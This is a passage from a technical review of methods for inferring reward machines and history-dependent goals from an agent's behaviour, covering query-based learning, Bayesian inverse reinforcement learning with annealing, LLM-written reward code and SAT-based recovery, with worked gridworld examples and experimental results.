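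In their example, a robot is 70% confident that it only has to put out a bowl and 30% confident that it must put out a plate first. Both rules forbid placing the fork. Putting out the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules, so a person's approval would teach the robot nothing. Putting out only the bowl is acceptable with probability 0.7, and the person's answer would show which rule is right. Similarly, an investigator who could not decide between the drying rule and the fixed sequence should ask about a dry agent that goes straight to the charger.

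In simulations, Shah and colleagues compared this method with random queries and with extra demonstrations, giving each method the same number of traces. They ran 200 trials for each number of queries from one to six. The chosen queries led to beliefs closer to the true formula, and their advantage grew with the number of traces. Extra demonstrations made the robot about as confident as the queries did, but its beliefs were less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations raised the probability of formulas with too many constraints, a risk that also applies to repeated episodes of a deterministic network.

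They also asked 27 people to teach a real robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three queries each. After each person's teaching, the robot set the table correctly in all its test runs. The most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. Correct performance is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the correct specification, since several specifications can produce the same behaviour.

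### Who can answer when the subject is a trained network

The source of the answers determines whose goal these methods recover. Memarian and colleagues recover the task that the environment checks, and Shah and colleagues recover the one the participant had in mind. Recovering a trained network's goal requires answers from the network.

An investigator can run a network on almost any history that the simulator allows by choosing the agent's first moves and then letting the network act. For example, the investigator can steer the agent through water to X and watch it turn west. But the network outputs an action, not the answer to a membership query, which would be whether a trace such as "blue, yellow" counts as a success.

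Letting the episode continue after the agent reaches yellow helps only in some cases. If a wet agent recharges, then walks to a brown tile and returns to the charger, the first visit apparently did not satisfy its goal. If it wanders aimlessly instead, the task may be complete, or it may have failed in a way the agent cannot undo. In either case the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so its later behaviour cannot distinguish Done from Failed, and L* needs that distinction to fill in its first column.

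An agent's choices are more like answers to preference queries. A wet agent that turns west at X appears to prefer "blue, brown, yellow" to "blue, yellow". However, it chooses only among traces that are possible from its position, and its choice also depends on the length and risk of each route. REMAP needs to compare any two traces in the table, including ones that begin differently. It also needs a correct value for every counterexample, which the agent's behaviour can't supply however long we watch it.

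This leaves the investigator two options. One is to query the policy only about how it acts after a given history, as the active methods described later do. The other is to guess the labels and check whether they explain the actions, as *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* does. That method needs no teacher, because it selects among guesses by how likely they make the observed behaviour.

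### Machines fitted to observed rewards

Several methods answer queries using the rewards the environment gives. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, the agent knows how the environment works but not what it rewards. One example is a treasure hunt in which the agent must find a map, buy equipment or hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it. To answer a membership query, the agent tries to produce the required sequence of events and records the rewards. Rens and Raskin assume that the agent can restart at any time, since it might otherwise use up its only chance to find the map.

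*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent knows how the environment works. The agent learns two sets of action values, one for producing the traces that L* queries and one for earning reward under the current machine. In gridworld tests, it reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than three other methods, some of which never reached one. Xu and colleagues also prove that if episodes have a maximum length and rewards take finitely many values, some machine reproduces the rewards exactly. The proof gives the machine a separate node for each step of each possible trajectory, so an exact fit alone is not evidence that a machine captures any real structure.

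Noisy rewards make that problem worse. If the price of gold varies slightly between episodes, an ordinary learner may find no machine that fits, or may add nodes to explain the variation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each transition give a random reward that varies around a mean. Their algorithm searches for the smallest machine whose means lie within a known distance of the observed rewards. It requires that the noise never hides the difference between two transitions with different means. The algorithm does not need the exact distributions, because machines with the same means have the same optimal policy.

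In all three methods, the agent only collects data. If an agent with a different goal produced the same traces, it would receive the same rewards, and the inferred machine would be the same. Like the reward-based methods of Hyde and Santos and of Krug and Neider, these methods therefore describe the training signal, which may differ from the agent's goal.

Their output is still useful for comparison with a machine inferred from behaviour. A standard equivalence check, such as the one Hsiung and colleagues used for their simulated teacher, can find a trace on which two machines differ. For the drying rule and the fixed sequence, the shortest such trace is a single label, yellow. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for it, while under the fixed sequence the task is still unfinished. This trace corresponds to the test suggested above, in which a dry agent can go straight to the charger.

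## Inferring reward machines with numeric rewards

Some goals can be met to different degrees. In the coffee gridworld from the first section, strong coffee has a reward of 2 and weak coffee has a reward of 1, and a DFA cannot represent the difference. An agent's behaviour can still reveal it when the better outcome takes more steps to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent will walk six extra steps for strong coffee but not seven, because $2 \times 0.9^6 \approx 1.06$ is more than 1 and $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$ is less. An investigator who saw the agent accept a detour of six steps and refuse one of seven could conclude that the ratio of the two rewards lies between 1.88 and 2.09.

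Topper and colleagues infer reward machines with numeric rewards from the agent's behaviour alone. Their method defines a posterior probability for every reward machine of a given size and searches for the most probable one. REMAP and the methods that fit observed rewards also produce machines with numeric rewards, but they get the numbers from a teacher or from the environment.

### Placing the demonstration inside each candidate

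As in the first section, each entry in the demonstration includes the labels seen so far. It does not include a node, because each candidate machine has its own nodes. Suppose the agent crosses water, reaches X and goes west, with the label history blue, none. These labels take the recharge machine to Wet, so under this candidate the entry is a choice of west at (X, Wet). A machine that ignores water is still in its starting node, so under that candidate the same entry is a choice at (X, Start). When the agent returns to X from the brown tile, the next entry is at (X, Dry) under the recharge machine. Under the other machine it is at (X, Start) again, which means the agent made two opposite choices in the same situation.

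The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each entry. It depends on the value of each action, so the algorithm has to solve a new product process for every machine it considers.

A machine with three nodes, five labels and two reward values has 15 cells, one for each combination of node and label. Each cell contains one of three next nodes and one of two rewards, so there are $6^{15}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{11}$, possible machines. Some of these are duplicates, because swapping the names of the two nodes other than the starting one does not change how a machine behaves. Topper and colleagues exclude machines that never give a reward, as well as machines with nodes that no sequence of labels can reach, since these behave like smaller machines.

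The 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which searched 930 candidate specifications, would be too slow here. Topper and colleagues' problems involve millions of specifications, and they estimate that working out which ones imply which others would take weeks or months.

### A prior for machines that seldom change

Topper and colleagues began with a uniform prior, but found it useful to favour self-loops, which leave the machine in the same node, and rewards of zero. This suits tasks in which most events make no difference at most stages. Let $p_t$ be the prior probability that a cell is a self-loop and $p_r$ the probability that it pays zero. The remaining probability is shared equally among the other nodes and the other rewards. For a machine with $n$ nodes, $m$ labels, $G$ possible reward values, $i$ cells that pay zero and $j$ self-loops, the prior is

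$$P(R) \propto p_r^{\,i} \left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j} \left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}.$$

They set $p_t = 3/5$ and $p_r = 3/4$. With three nodes and two reward values, a self-loop then has probability 3/5 and a transition to each of the other two nodes has probability 1/5. A reward of 0 has probability 3/4 and a reward of 1 has probability 1/4. The defaults are a self-loop and a reward of 0, and each departure from them divides the prior by three.

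The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. A wet agent can go straight to a charger, arriving two steps after its first move, or dry off on a brown tile on the way to a second charger, arriving five steps after its first move. The discount factor is 0.9 and the rationality $\alpha$ is 10. The agent chooses to dry off first. The calculation includes only these two routes and only the agent's first move.

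| Machine | Value of going straight there | Value of drying first | Probability of drying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores water | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ | 0.10 |
| Pays only a dry agent | 0 | $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ | 0.997 |

One such choice favours the history-dependent machine by a factor of about 10. Suppose this machine has three more departures from the defaults than the other, so the prior favours the other by a factor of 27. The posterior odds are then about 2.7 to 1 against the history-dependent machine after one such choice, and 3.7 to 1 in its favour after two.

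The prior penalizes the complete recharge machine from the first section slightly more. That machine departs from the defaults seven times, with six transitions to a different node and one cell with a reward of 1. A three-node machine that ignores water needs only three departures: a reward of 1 for yellow, a transition on yellow to one dead end, and a transition on red to another. The prior therefore favours the three-node machine by a factor of 81. Two choices put the recharge machine ahead by only 1.2 to 1, but a third makes it 12 to 1.

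If the agent never gets wet, its choices may be about equally probable under both machines, so the prior decides between them. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove a version of this for models of an environment in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. If two models give exactly the same probability to everything a policy can produce, their posterior odds stay at the prior odds however long the policy runs. They add that a learner who sees only one run cannot tell this from slow learning. More demonstrations in which the agent stays dry would not help an investigator tell the two machines apart.

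### Annealing with an unsoftened prior

Bayesian IRL for Markov rewards often averages many rewards sampled from the posterior. It is not clear what averaging two reward machines would mean, since no transition is halfway between moving to Wet and staying in Dry. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine, using simulated annealing, as in the guided search for DFAs in the previous section.

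The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. In early trials, each proposal changed a single transition or reward, which was often too little to escape a local optimum. The final algorithm changes each transition and each reward independently with some probability and always changes at least one. In the recharge experiment, this probability falls from 0.5 to 1/16. With 15 transitions and 15 rewards, the average number of changes per proposal therefore falls from about 15 to about two.

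The choice of $\alpha$ caused a further difficulty. If it is too low, machines that fit the demonstration less well can look more plausible than the true one. If it is too high, even similar machines have extremely different likelihoods, and the search gets stuck. Topper and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 50 and relied on the temperature $T$ to reduce the differences. Standard annealing would accept a proposal $R_2$ in place of the current machine $R_1$ with probability

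$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)\,P(R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)\,P(R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\right).$$

This rule softens the prior along with the likelihood. In the recharge experiment, the temperature starts at 500,000 and falls to 200. Even at 200, a prior factor of 27 shrinks to $27^{1/200} \approx 1.02$. The modified rule takes the prior out of the bracket:

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$

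Suppose a proposal fits the demonstration exactly as well as the current machine but has three more departures from the defaults. The standard rule accepts it 98% of the time at a temperature of 200, and the modified rule accepts it 4% of the time.

The change also affects which machine the algorithm selects. At the end, it ranks the machines it has seen by the full prior times the softened likelihood at the lowest temperature. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/200 makes 1,000 episodes count as much as five. In the illustration above, with $\alpha$ raised to 50, one decision to dry off would contribute about 11 nats without softening, enough to overcome a prior factor of 81. With softening it contributes 0.055 nats, so the recharge machine needs about 80 such decisions. The method can therefore overlook a rule that the agent rarely had occasion to follow, even if each occasion gave clear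 evidence for it.

### Three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on the recharge task and two office tasks. In the coffee task, the agent must bring coffee to the office without stepping on decorations, and each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. In the two-coffee task, one coffee machine makes weak coffee and the other makes strong coffee. For each task, they ran the search three times and kept the reward machine with the highest score. They then trained an agent on that reward machine and measured its average true reward over 100 episodes.

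| Task | Nodes | Episodes in the demonstration | Machines sampled per run | Expert's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could do better than the expert because Topper and colleagues made the expert noisy, whereas the learner fully optimised the inferred reward. This is an advantage of inferring a goal over copying behaviour.

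The rewards in the table do not show whether the search found the true machine. It found the exact machine in the coffee task. In the two-coffee task, the inferred machine correctly gave a reward of 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak, but it had one wrong transition. An agent that stepped on a decoration while carrying strong coffee would move to the node for carrying weak coffee instead of failing. The mistake did not affect the reward because an optimal agent avoids decorations.

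In the recharge task, the inferred machine gave a reward for reaching the charger and none for touching lava, but it missed the rule that recharging while wet earns nothing. That rule makes the task depend on history, so the method missed the part of the task it was designed to find. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely got wet, so the demonstration contained little evidence of the rule. The learner still earned the full reward because the best route on that map does not cross water. On a map where it had to cross water, an agent trained on this machine might recharge while wet and earn nothing.

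The coffee result is better evidence that the method can recover a reward machine's memory. The agent must fetch coffee before every successful delivery, so the demonstration contains many choices that only a machine with memory can explain.

Topper and colleagues also gave the algorithm information that an investigator of a trained network might not have: the true number of nodes, the possible reward values, the labelling function and the environment's dynamics. In the two-coffee task, the search therefore had only to assign the known values to the right transitions, not discover that strong coffee was worth 2 rather than 1.5. An investigator could get the dynamics from a simulator, but could not look up the number of nodes in a network's goal. Topper and colleagues suggest sampling methods that can add and remove nodes during the search, but did not try them. Murjani and Patel note that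 priors over automata exist, but say these model plain sequences, without actions or a policy.

The search examined at most 6,000 of the possible recharge machines, with no guarantee that the best was among them. Shehab and colleagues later studied what data would guarantee recovery. The search also returns only one machine, so its output would not show whether a second had almost the same posterior probability, as in the 1.2 to 1 case above. An investigator should therefore keep the runners-up as well.

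### Separating the structure from the numbers

Inference is easier if a person supplies the nodes and transitions and leaves only the rewards to be inferred. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), an engineer specifies the machine but leaves the reward values blank, as "holes". The conditions on its transitions can include counts, such as how often the agent opened a door before it found the key. The engineer can also constrain the values that fill the holes. For example, if the rewards for two events must add up to zero or less, an agent cannot gain reward by alternating between them.

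The machine's output is not differentiable with respect to the holes, so Zhou and Li use two neural networks to fill them. One network learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's trajectories from those of a learning agent. The other proposes values for the holes and is trained to favour those that make the machine's rewards resemble the first network's. The learning agent then trains on rewards from the most probable machine so far, and the cycle repeats.

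Zhou and Li tested their method on three gridworld tasks in which an agent must find keys and get through locked doors. With ten demonstrations, the agents reached high returns. Two IRL methods that used a neural network as the reward instead of a reward machine had returns close to zero. One of these was GAIL, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a network cannot distinguish from the expert's. Zhou and Li's method needed only one demonstration to reach a return of at least 0.8 in two tasks and 0.7 in the third. The values inferred on an 8-by-8 grid also sped up training on a 16-by-16 grid.

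The engineer supplied much of the necessary information. When Zhou and Li removed the constraints, the method failed to reach high performance on two of the three tasks. Constraining only the signs of the rewards restored it. The engineer also decided what the machine records, so this approach cannot discover a drying rule that nobody has thought of.

The inferred machines give rewards for intermediate steps, such as unlocking a door, because these rewards help an agent learn. An expert who cared only about reaching the final object would unlock the same doors. Good training results therefore show that the rewards are useful, but not that the expert values each step in proportion to its reward.

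Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward machine from demonstrations in two stages. They first find the nodes and transitions with the criterion of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which ranks machines by how well they narrow down the labels that can come next. They then add the node to the agent's observation and use maximum entropy IRL to fit a numeric weight for each proposition in each node. The second stage needs no list of possible reward values, but the method needs a labelling function and an upper limit on the number of nodes.

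In an office gridworld, this method learned all four history-dependent tasks, including delivering both coffee and mail and patrolling four places in order. Two standard IRL methods without memory failed on all of them. However, the machine for the coffee-and-mail task had six nodes, when four are enough. Saqur and colleagues trace one of its transitions to the expert's habit of passing through location D on the way to the coffee. Passing D helps to predict the next label, so the first stage added a node for it, even though D is not part of the task.

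Topper and colleagues' method is partly protected against this mistake. If D is on the shortest route to the coffee, the simpler machine already explains why the agent goes there. Adding a node for D would then improve the likelihood little, if at all, and would lower the machine's prior probability.

Saqur and colleagues also tested a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch coloured balls in the right order or under the right conditions. With 16 demonstrations, the method learned three of the four tasks. The fourth combined the conditions of the other three and needed seven nodes, and the method did worse on it than IRL without memory. They suspect that the first stage produced a wrong structure. The second stage only fits numbers to a fixed structure, so it cannot correct such a mistake.

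### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) replaces the reward machine with a reward function written in Python. A language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes candidate functions. A candidate scores high on fitness if it gives large values to the expert's states and small values to the others. The language model then revises the fitter candidates, using their source code and examples of states they scored incorrectly, and the search keeps the best versions. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best function, and its trajectories become further negative examples.

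Such a program can express the drying rule because it can store information about earlier steps. Sapora and colleagues formally define the reward as a function of the current state, but they prompt the language model to write a class that may keep data between steps, and the system creates a fresh copy of it for each episode. One of their published examples, a reward for setting a timer on a phone, has a step counter and a flag that records whether the agent has achieved the goal. A *wet* flag would work in the same way. A program could even keep an unlimited count, such as the difference between visits to brown and visits to blue, which no reward machine can do.

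The search does little to push the language model to use this memory, because the fitness score is an average over states. In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as a positive example. One of these tasks is to open two doors in a given order, and the generated rewards often ignored the order. If both doors are open at the end regardless of the order, the last state does not show which one the agent opened first.

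Sapora and colleagues consider this easy to fix, either by adding a relevant negative trajectory or by treating everything the learner does as negative. The first fix requires an investigator to already suspect that the order matters. The second doesn't, but it works only if the learner happens to open the doors in the wrong order, and it also marks the learner's correct episodes as negative.

On tasks that depend mainly on the current state, the method needed few demonstrations. With eight expert trajectories for each of 20 BabyAI tasks, it found programs that ranked every expert state above every negative one. An agent trained on a single program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 expert trajectories per task.

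These programs give graded rewards, but the demonstrations do little to determine the amounts. The timer program gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits, and 100 for the complete time. A program that gave 50 for the complete time would separate the finished states from the others almost as well. The language model generated these amounts to guide a learner, and the method has no Boltzmann model to test them against the expert's trade-offs. An investigator could use the code as a source of candidate events and memory variables, then score them with a likelihood like that of Topper and colleagues.

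## Which reward machines the behaviour can tell apart

The searches described so far return a machine without showing whether a different one would have fitted equally well. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) assume the investigator knows exactly how the agent acts after every history up to some length, and work out which machines could produce that behaviour. The method needs a labelling function and an upper limit on the number of nodes, but no observed rewards, list of possible reward values or teacher.

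### The prefix tree policy

The agent chooses its actions from the environment state $s$ and its current node $u$, so its policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s,u)$. The investigator sees the states and their labels but not the node. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the same behaviour in terms of the sequence of labels $\sigma$ seen so far:

$$\pi_{PTP}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

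Here $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches from its starting node after reading $\sigma$. The prefix tree policy $\pi_{PTP}$ is defined only for label sequences that the environment can produce, each paired with the states in which that sequence can end. Its depth-$l$ restriction covers sequences of up to $l$ labels.

For the recharge agent at square X, the prefix tree policy has separate entries for different routes. After "none", meaning that the agent has crossed only white tiles, it mostly goes east. After "blue, none" it mostly goes west, and after "blue, none, brown, none" it mostly goes east again. (These sequences merge consecutive white tiles.)

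Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. With the bonus, each machine has exactly one optimal policy and therefore one prefix tree policy. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their prefix tree policies are the same. An investigator cannot tell such machines apart by observing an optimal agent in that environment, and so can recover at most the class of machines equivalent to the true one. A minimal machine is one with the fewest nodes in its class.

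### Separating pairs

The method rests on a short lemma. Suppose that for some state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\pi_{PTP}(a \mid s, \sigma) \neq \pi_{PTP}(a \mid s, \sigma').$$

Then $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ lead to different nodes. If both led to the same node $u$, both sides would equal $\pi(a \mid s,u)$ by the definition above, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

Two such histories form a separating pair, as "blue, none" and "blue, none, brown, none" do at X. The lemma holds in only one direction, as the earlier example of a wet and a dry agent in the same corridor showed.

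The proof assumes only that the agent's choice depends on its state and node. The agent doesn't have to act optimally, and the investigator doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. The lemma therefore applies widely, but a pair shows only that the agent remembers something, and linking that memory to its reward requires assuming optimality. For example, an agent that alternates between two equally good routes out of habit acts differently in the same state after different histories. The pair correctly shows that the agent remembers which route it took last, but the agent's goal doesn't depend on that.

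### From pairs to a machine

The next step is to find a machine that keeps every separating pair apart. Shehab and colleagues give this problem to a SAT solver. For a machine with $n$ nodes, the variable $b_{ikj}$ is 1 if label $k$ takes node $i$ to node $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each node must have exactly one next node for each label. If $B_k$ is the matrix of the variables for label $k$, and $e_1$ is a column with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, then the column

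$$v_\sigma = B_{k_m}^{\top} \cdots B_{k_2}^{\top} B_{k_1}^{\top} e_1$$

has a single 1, which marks the node that the machine reaches after the labels $k_1, \dots, k_m$. For each separating pair, the solver requires that $v_\sigma$ and $v_{\sigma'}$ never have a 1 in the same place.

An optional non-stuttering constraint requires that if a label takes the machine into a node, repeating that label leaves it there. Like merging repeated colours in the guided search for DFAs, this constraint suits tasks where the time spent on a tile makes no difference, such as the recharge task.

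A two-node machine that reads only the labels none, blue and brown shows how quickly the pairs narrow the choice. Non-stuttering leaves three possible transition rules for each label: stay put, always go to node 1, or always go to node 2. That makes 27 machines. The pair from X, "blue, none" and "blue, none, brown, none", eliminates all but three:

| Effect of blue | Effect of brown | What node 2 records |
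|---|---|---|
| None | Go to node 2 | The agent has been on brown |
| Go to node 1 | Go to node 2 | The agent has been on brown since it last touched water |
| Go to node 2 | Go to node 1 | The agent is wet |

In the first two machines, an agent that has touched neither water nor brown is in the same node as a wet one. A second pair, "none" and "blue, none", rules out both machines and leaves only the *wet* bit, because only a dry agent goes straight from X to the charger. Without this pair, the investigator could not have excluded the first machine, which fits the fixed sequence "brown, then yellow".

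The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution, so it returns a machine with as few nodes as the pairs allow. Without the pairs, it would return a trivial one-node machine, which satisfies all the other constraints.

The solver finds the nodes and transitions but not the rewards. Once these are fixed, the investigator can form the product process and copy the agent's observed action probabilities onto its pairs of state and node. What remains is ordinary IRL. For an agent with the entropy bonus, optimality means that

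$$\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s,u) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\big[\delta_r(u, L(s')) + \gamma V(s',u')\big] - V(s,u),$$

where $u'$ is the node that follows $u$ on the label of $s'$. The unknowns are the machine's payments $\delta_r$ and the values $V$, and both enter linearly. For the recharge task on the 8-by-8 grid, there are at most 768 equations (one for each action at each pair), with 15 payments and 192 values to find. This step does need the transition probabilities.

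The fitting step can fail even when the solver has succeeded. Suppose an agent seeks brown tiles until it passes through a one-way door and avoids them afterwards. It never stands on the same square both before and after the door, so no separating pair arises and the solver returns a single node. But a single reward for brown can't account for both the seeking and the avoiding. Shehab and colleagues state that their algorithm always recovers a policy-equivalent machine from long enough histories, but their proof covers only the transitions. Here, an investigator would have to add a node or use the general form of reward machine, in which a reward can depend on the square as well as the label. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works with that form.

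### How long the histories must be

The number of separating pairs grows without limit as histories get longer, so the solver can never receive them all. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to length $|S|\,u_{max}^2$ are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{max}$ is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. Any machine within that size limit that separates all the pairs up to this length also separates all the longer ones.

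The proof is by contradiction. If the claim were false, some learned machine would handle every pair of histories up to the bound but end in the same node after both histories of some longer pair $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, although the agent acts differently after them in the same state $s^*$. When the true and learned machines run side by side as the agent moves, each step gives a triple of the environment state, the true machine's node and the learned machine's node. There are at most $|S|\,u_{max}^2$ different triples, so a history longer than this must visit one of them twice. Cutting out everything between the two visits gives a shorter history that the environment can still produce and that ends in the same triple.

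Repeating the cut shortens each history to the bound or below. The shortened histories still end in $s^*$ and reach the same true nodes, so the agent still acts differently after them. Both also still reach the same learned node. They are therefore a separating pair within the bound that the learned machine does not separate, which contradicts the assumption that it separates every such pair.

In the patrol task, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid visits four rooms in the order A, B, C, D and earns 1 each time it completes the round. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. With four moves available, there are about $10^{154}$ action sequences of that length, too many to examine. But a depth of 6 was enough. The solver then found six four-node machines, which were all the same machine with the names of its three non-starting nodes rearranged. The bound is much larger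 because it covers environments where the agent might have to pass through every triple before reaching the informative one. On a small open grid, the agent can reach every room in a few steps.

An investigator can use such a result as a stopping rule. By the lemma, the true machine separates every pair, so it is always among the solutions if the solver considers machines that large. If those solutions are all renamings of one machine, that machine must be the true one. When the histories are too short, a smaller machine may also fit, and being the only one of its size that fits is no evidence that it is correct.

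### Rooms and blocks

The other exact tests used a 3-by-3 version of the patrol task, with a hallway between the rooms, and two tasks in which a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. The table gives the results with the non-stuttering constraint.

| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Bound | Depth used | Separating pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
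| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
| Stack | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
| Stack and avoid | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.5 s |

The environment with the hallway is smaller but requires longer histories. To reach the last node, the agent must now produce the labels A, hallway, B, hallway, C instead of A, B, C. The required depth therefore depends on how the environment arranges the events as well as on the sizes in the bound.

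The non-stuttering constraint lets the method treat sequences that differ only by repeated labels as the same and discard the longer copies. Without it, the patrol task had 168,341 separating pairs instead of 7,264. Solving took about nine times as long, and the time spent writing the pairs out as constraints grew by a much larger factor.

In the stack task, the robot had to build three arrangements in order, and the solver recovered the true machine up to renaming. The outcome was different in the stack-and-avoid task, where the robot had to build one arrangement and then a second, and earned 1 at every step after that. If it passed through a forbidden arrangement, it earned 0.2 immediately and nothing after that. The true machine has four nodes: two for progress, one for success and one for failure.

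Nothing the robot does after success or failure affects its reward, so the entropy bonus makes it act uniformly at random in both cases. A history that leads to success and one that leads to failure therefore never form a separating pair. The solver found a three-node machine in which success and failure are the same node.

Merging the nodes can still keep the good outcome distinct from the bad one, because the machine can give different rewards on the transitions into the merged node. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth about 100 on arrival. A three-node machine could give 100 once for the second arrangement, 0.2 for the forbidden one and nothing afterwards, and the robot would behave identically. The recharge machine in the first section merged Done and Failed into Over in the same way. The behaviour before the end shows which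 outcome the robot prefers, but not whether success brings a continuing reward or a single one.

When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same data. Longer histories may rule out some of these machines but can't isolate the true one, although Shehab and colleagues take the result to mean that recovering it requires longer histories. The robot acts at random after both outcomes however long it runs, so a machine that merges them will always fit. That machine can also have a fourth node that no label leads to, and the transitions out of this node don't affect behaviour because the machine never enters it. An investigator who gets many solutions should therefore check whether they are policy-equivalent before collecting more data.

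### Working from a finite set of demonstrations

These results assume exact action probabilities. With recorded demonstrations, the investigator has to estimate each probability by counting how often the agent took an action in state $s$ after the labels $\sigma$. Two estimates almost always differ slightly by chance, so comparing them directly would classify nearly every pair of histories as a separating pair.

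Shehab and colleagues accept a pair only if the difference is too large to be a likely accident. Let $d$ be the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two estimated probabilities. If each estimate is within $d/2$ of the truth by the same measure, the true probabilities must differ. For $n_j$ visits to the state after history $j$, the chance of a larger error is at most

$$\delta_j = (2^{|A|} - 2)\, e^{-n_j (d/2)^2/2}.$$

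The method accepts the pair if $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is no more than a threshold $\alpha$ that the user chooses.

If a dry agent at X goes east 98% of the time, a wet agent goes east 2% of the time, and both otherwise go west, their behaviour differs by $d = 1.92$. With four actions and $\alpha = 0.001$, 23 visits after each history are then enough to tell them apart. If the frequencies were 60% and 40%, it would take 512. Visits can be pooled only if they follow the same label sequence, so an agent that reaches X after many different sequences may never visit it often enough after any one of them.

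Some accepted pairs will still be wrong, and one wrong pair can leave the solver with no solution. The method therefore switches to weighted MAX-SAT, in which the solver must satisfy the rules that make the machine well-formed but only has to satisfy as many of the separating pairs as it can.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. They trained a neural network to move the arm towards the current target, and switched the target as soon as the arm reached it. They recorded a million trajectories and divided the arm's continuous states into about 17.4 million cells. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the method accepted 1,472 pairs, of which 1.9% (about 28) were false. No machine satisfied all 1,472 pairs. Weighted MAX-SAT returned two different machines, each with two namings. Shehab and colleagues got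 the same two when they used the true machine to remove the false pairs, so the remaining ambiguity came from the million demonstrations and not from the errors.

Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.00001 reduced the share of false pairs only to 1.36%. If sampling error were the main cause, a threshold a hundred times stricter should probably have helped more. The division into cells is a likelier cause. Within the same cell, an arm arriving from one target may have a slightly different position or a different speed from an arm arriving from another, and it may act differently for that reason alone. The method would then attribute the difference in behaviour to memory of a goal, when it comes from information missing from the state.

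The other test used recordings of real mice in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. Shehab and colleagues took 200 trajectories, each 22 steps long, from mice that had been short of water. The labels were water, home and everything else. Limited to at most two nodes, the method found a unique machine. Its two nodes fit earlier findings that these mice go to the water first, then explore or return home after drinking.

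Nobody knows the mice's true reward machine, so this agreement can only show that the inferred one is plausible. The data could hardly have supported anything more detailed. With four actions and $\alpha = 0.001$, telling two histories apart takes at least 20 visits each to the same location, even when the behaviour after them is completely different, and the whole dataset has only 4,400 steps. The method was also limited to two nodes, so it could not have found a third stage if there was one.

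### Learning the labels as well

Shehab and colleagues remove the labelling function in their 2026 paper on raw state trajectories. They record histories as sequences of states and add variables to the SAT problem to assign each state one label. The solver must find labels and transitions that together keep every separating pair apart. A depth of $|S|\,u_{max}^2$ is still enough, because the triples in the proof don't involve the labels.

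They tested this on two tasks on a 4-by-4 grid, using histories of up to nine states. In the first, a robot travelled back and forth between a pickup square and a drop-off square while avoiding four dangerous squares. The solver returned 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. It gave one label to the pickup square, one to the drop-off square, one to the dangerous squares and a fourth to all the others. In the second task, the four-room patrol, it found 36 solutions, one for each combination of six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels.

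The learned labels are groups of squares without meanings and, like the guards of Krug and Neider, they apply only to this map.

There are far more state histories than label histories. On the patrol grid at depth 9, there were 382,000 histories and 414 million separating pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Most of the pairs were redundant, and the solver still recovered the true machine from a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final square, or at most 80,000 in total.

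### Choosing which histories to compare

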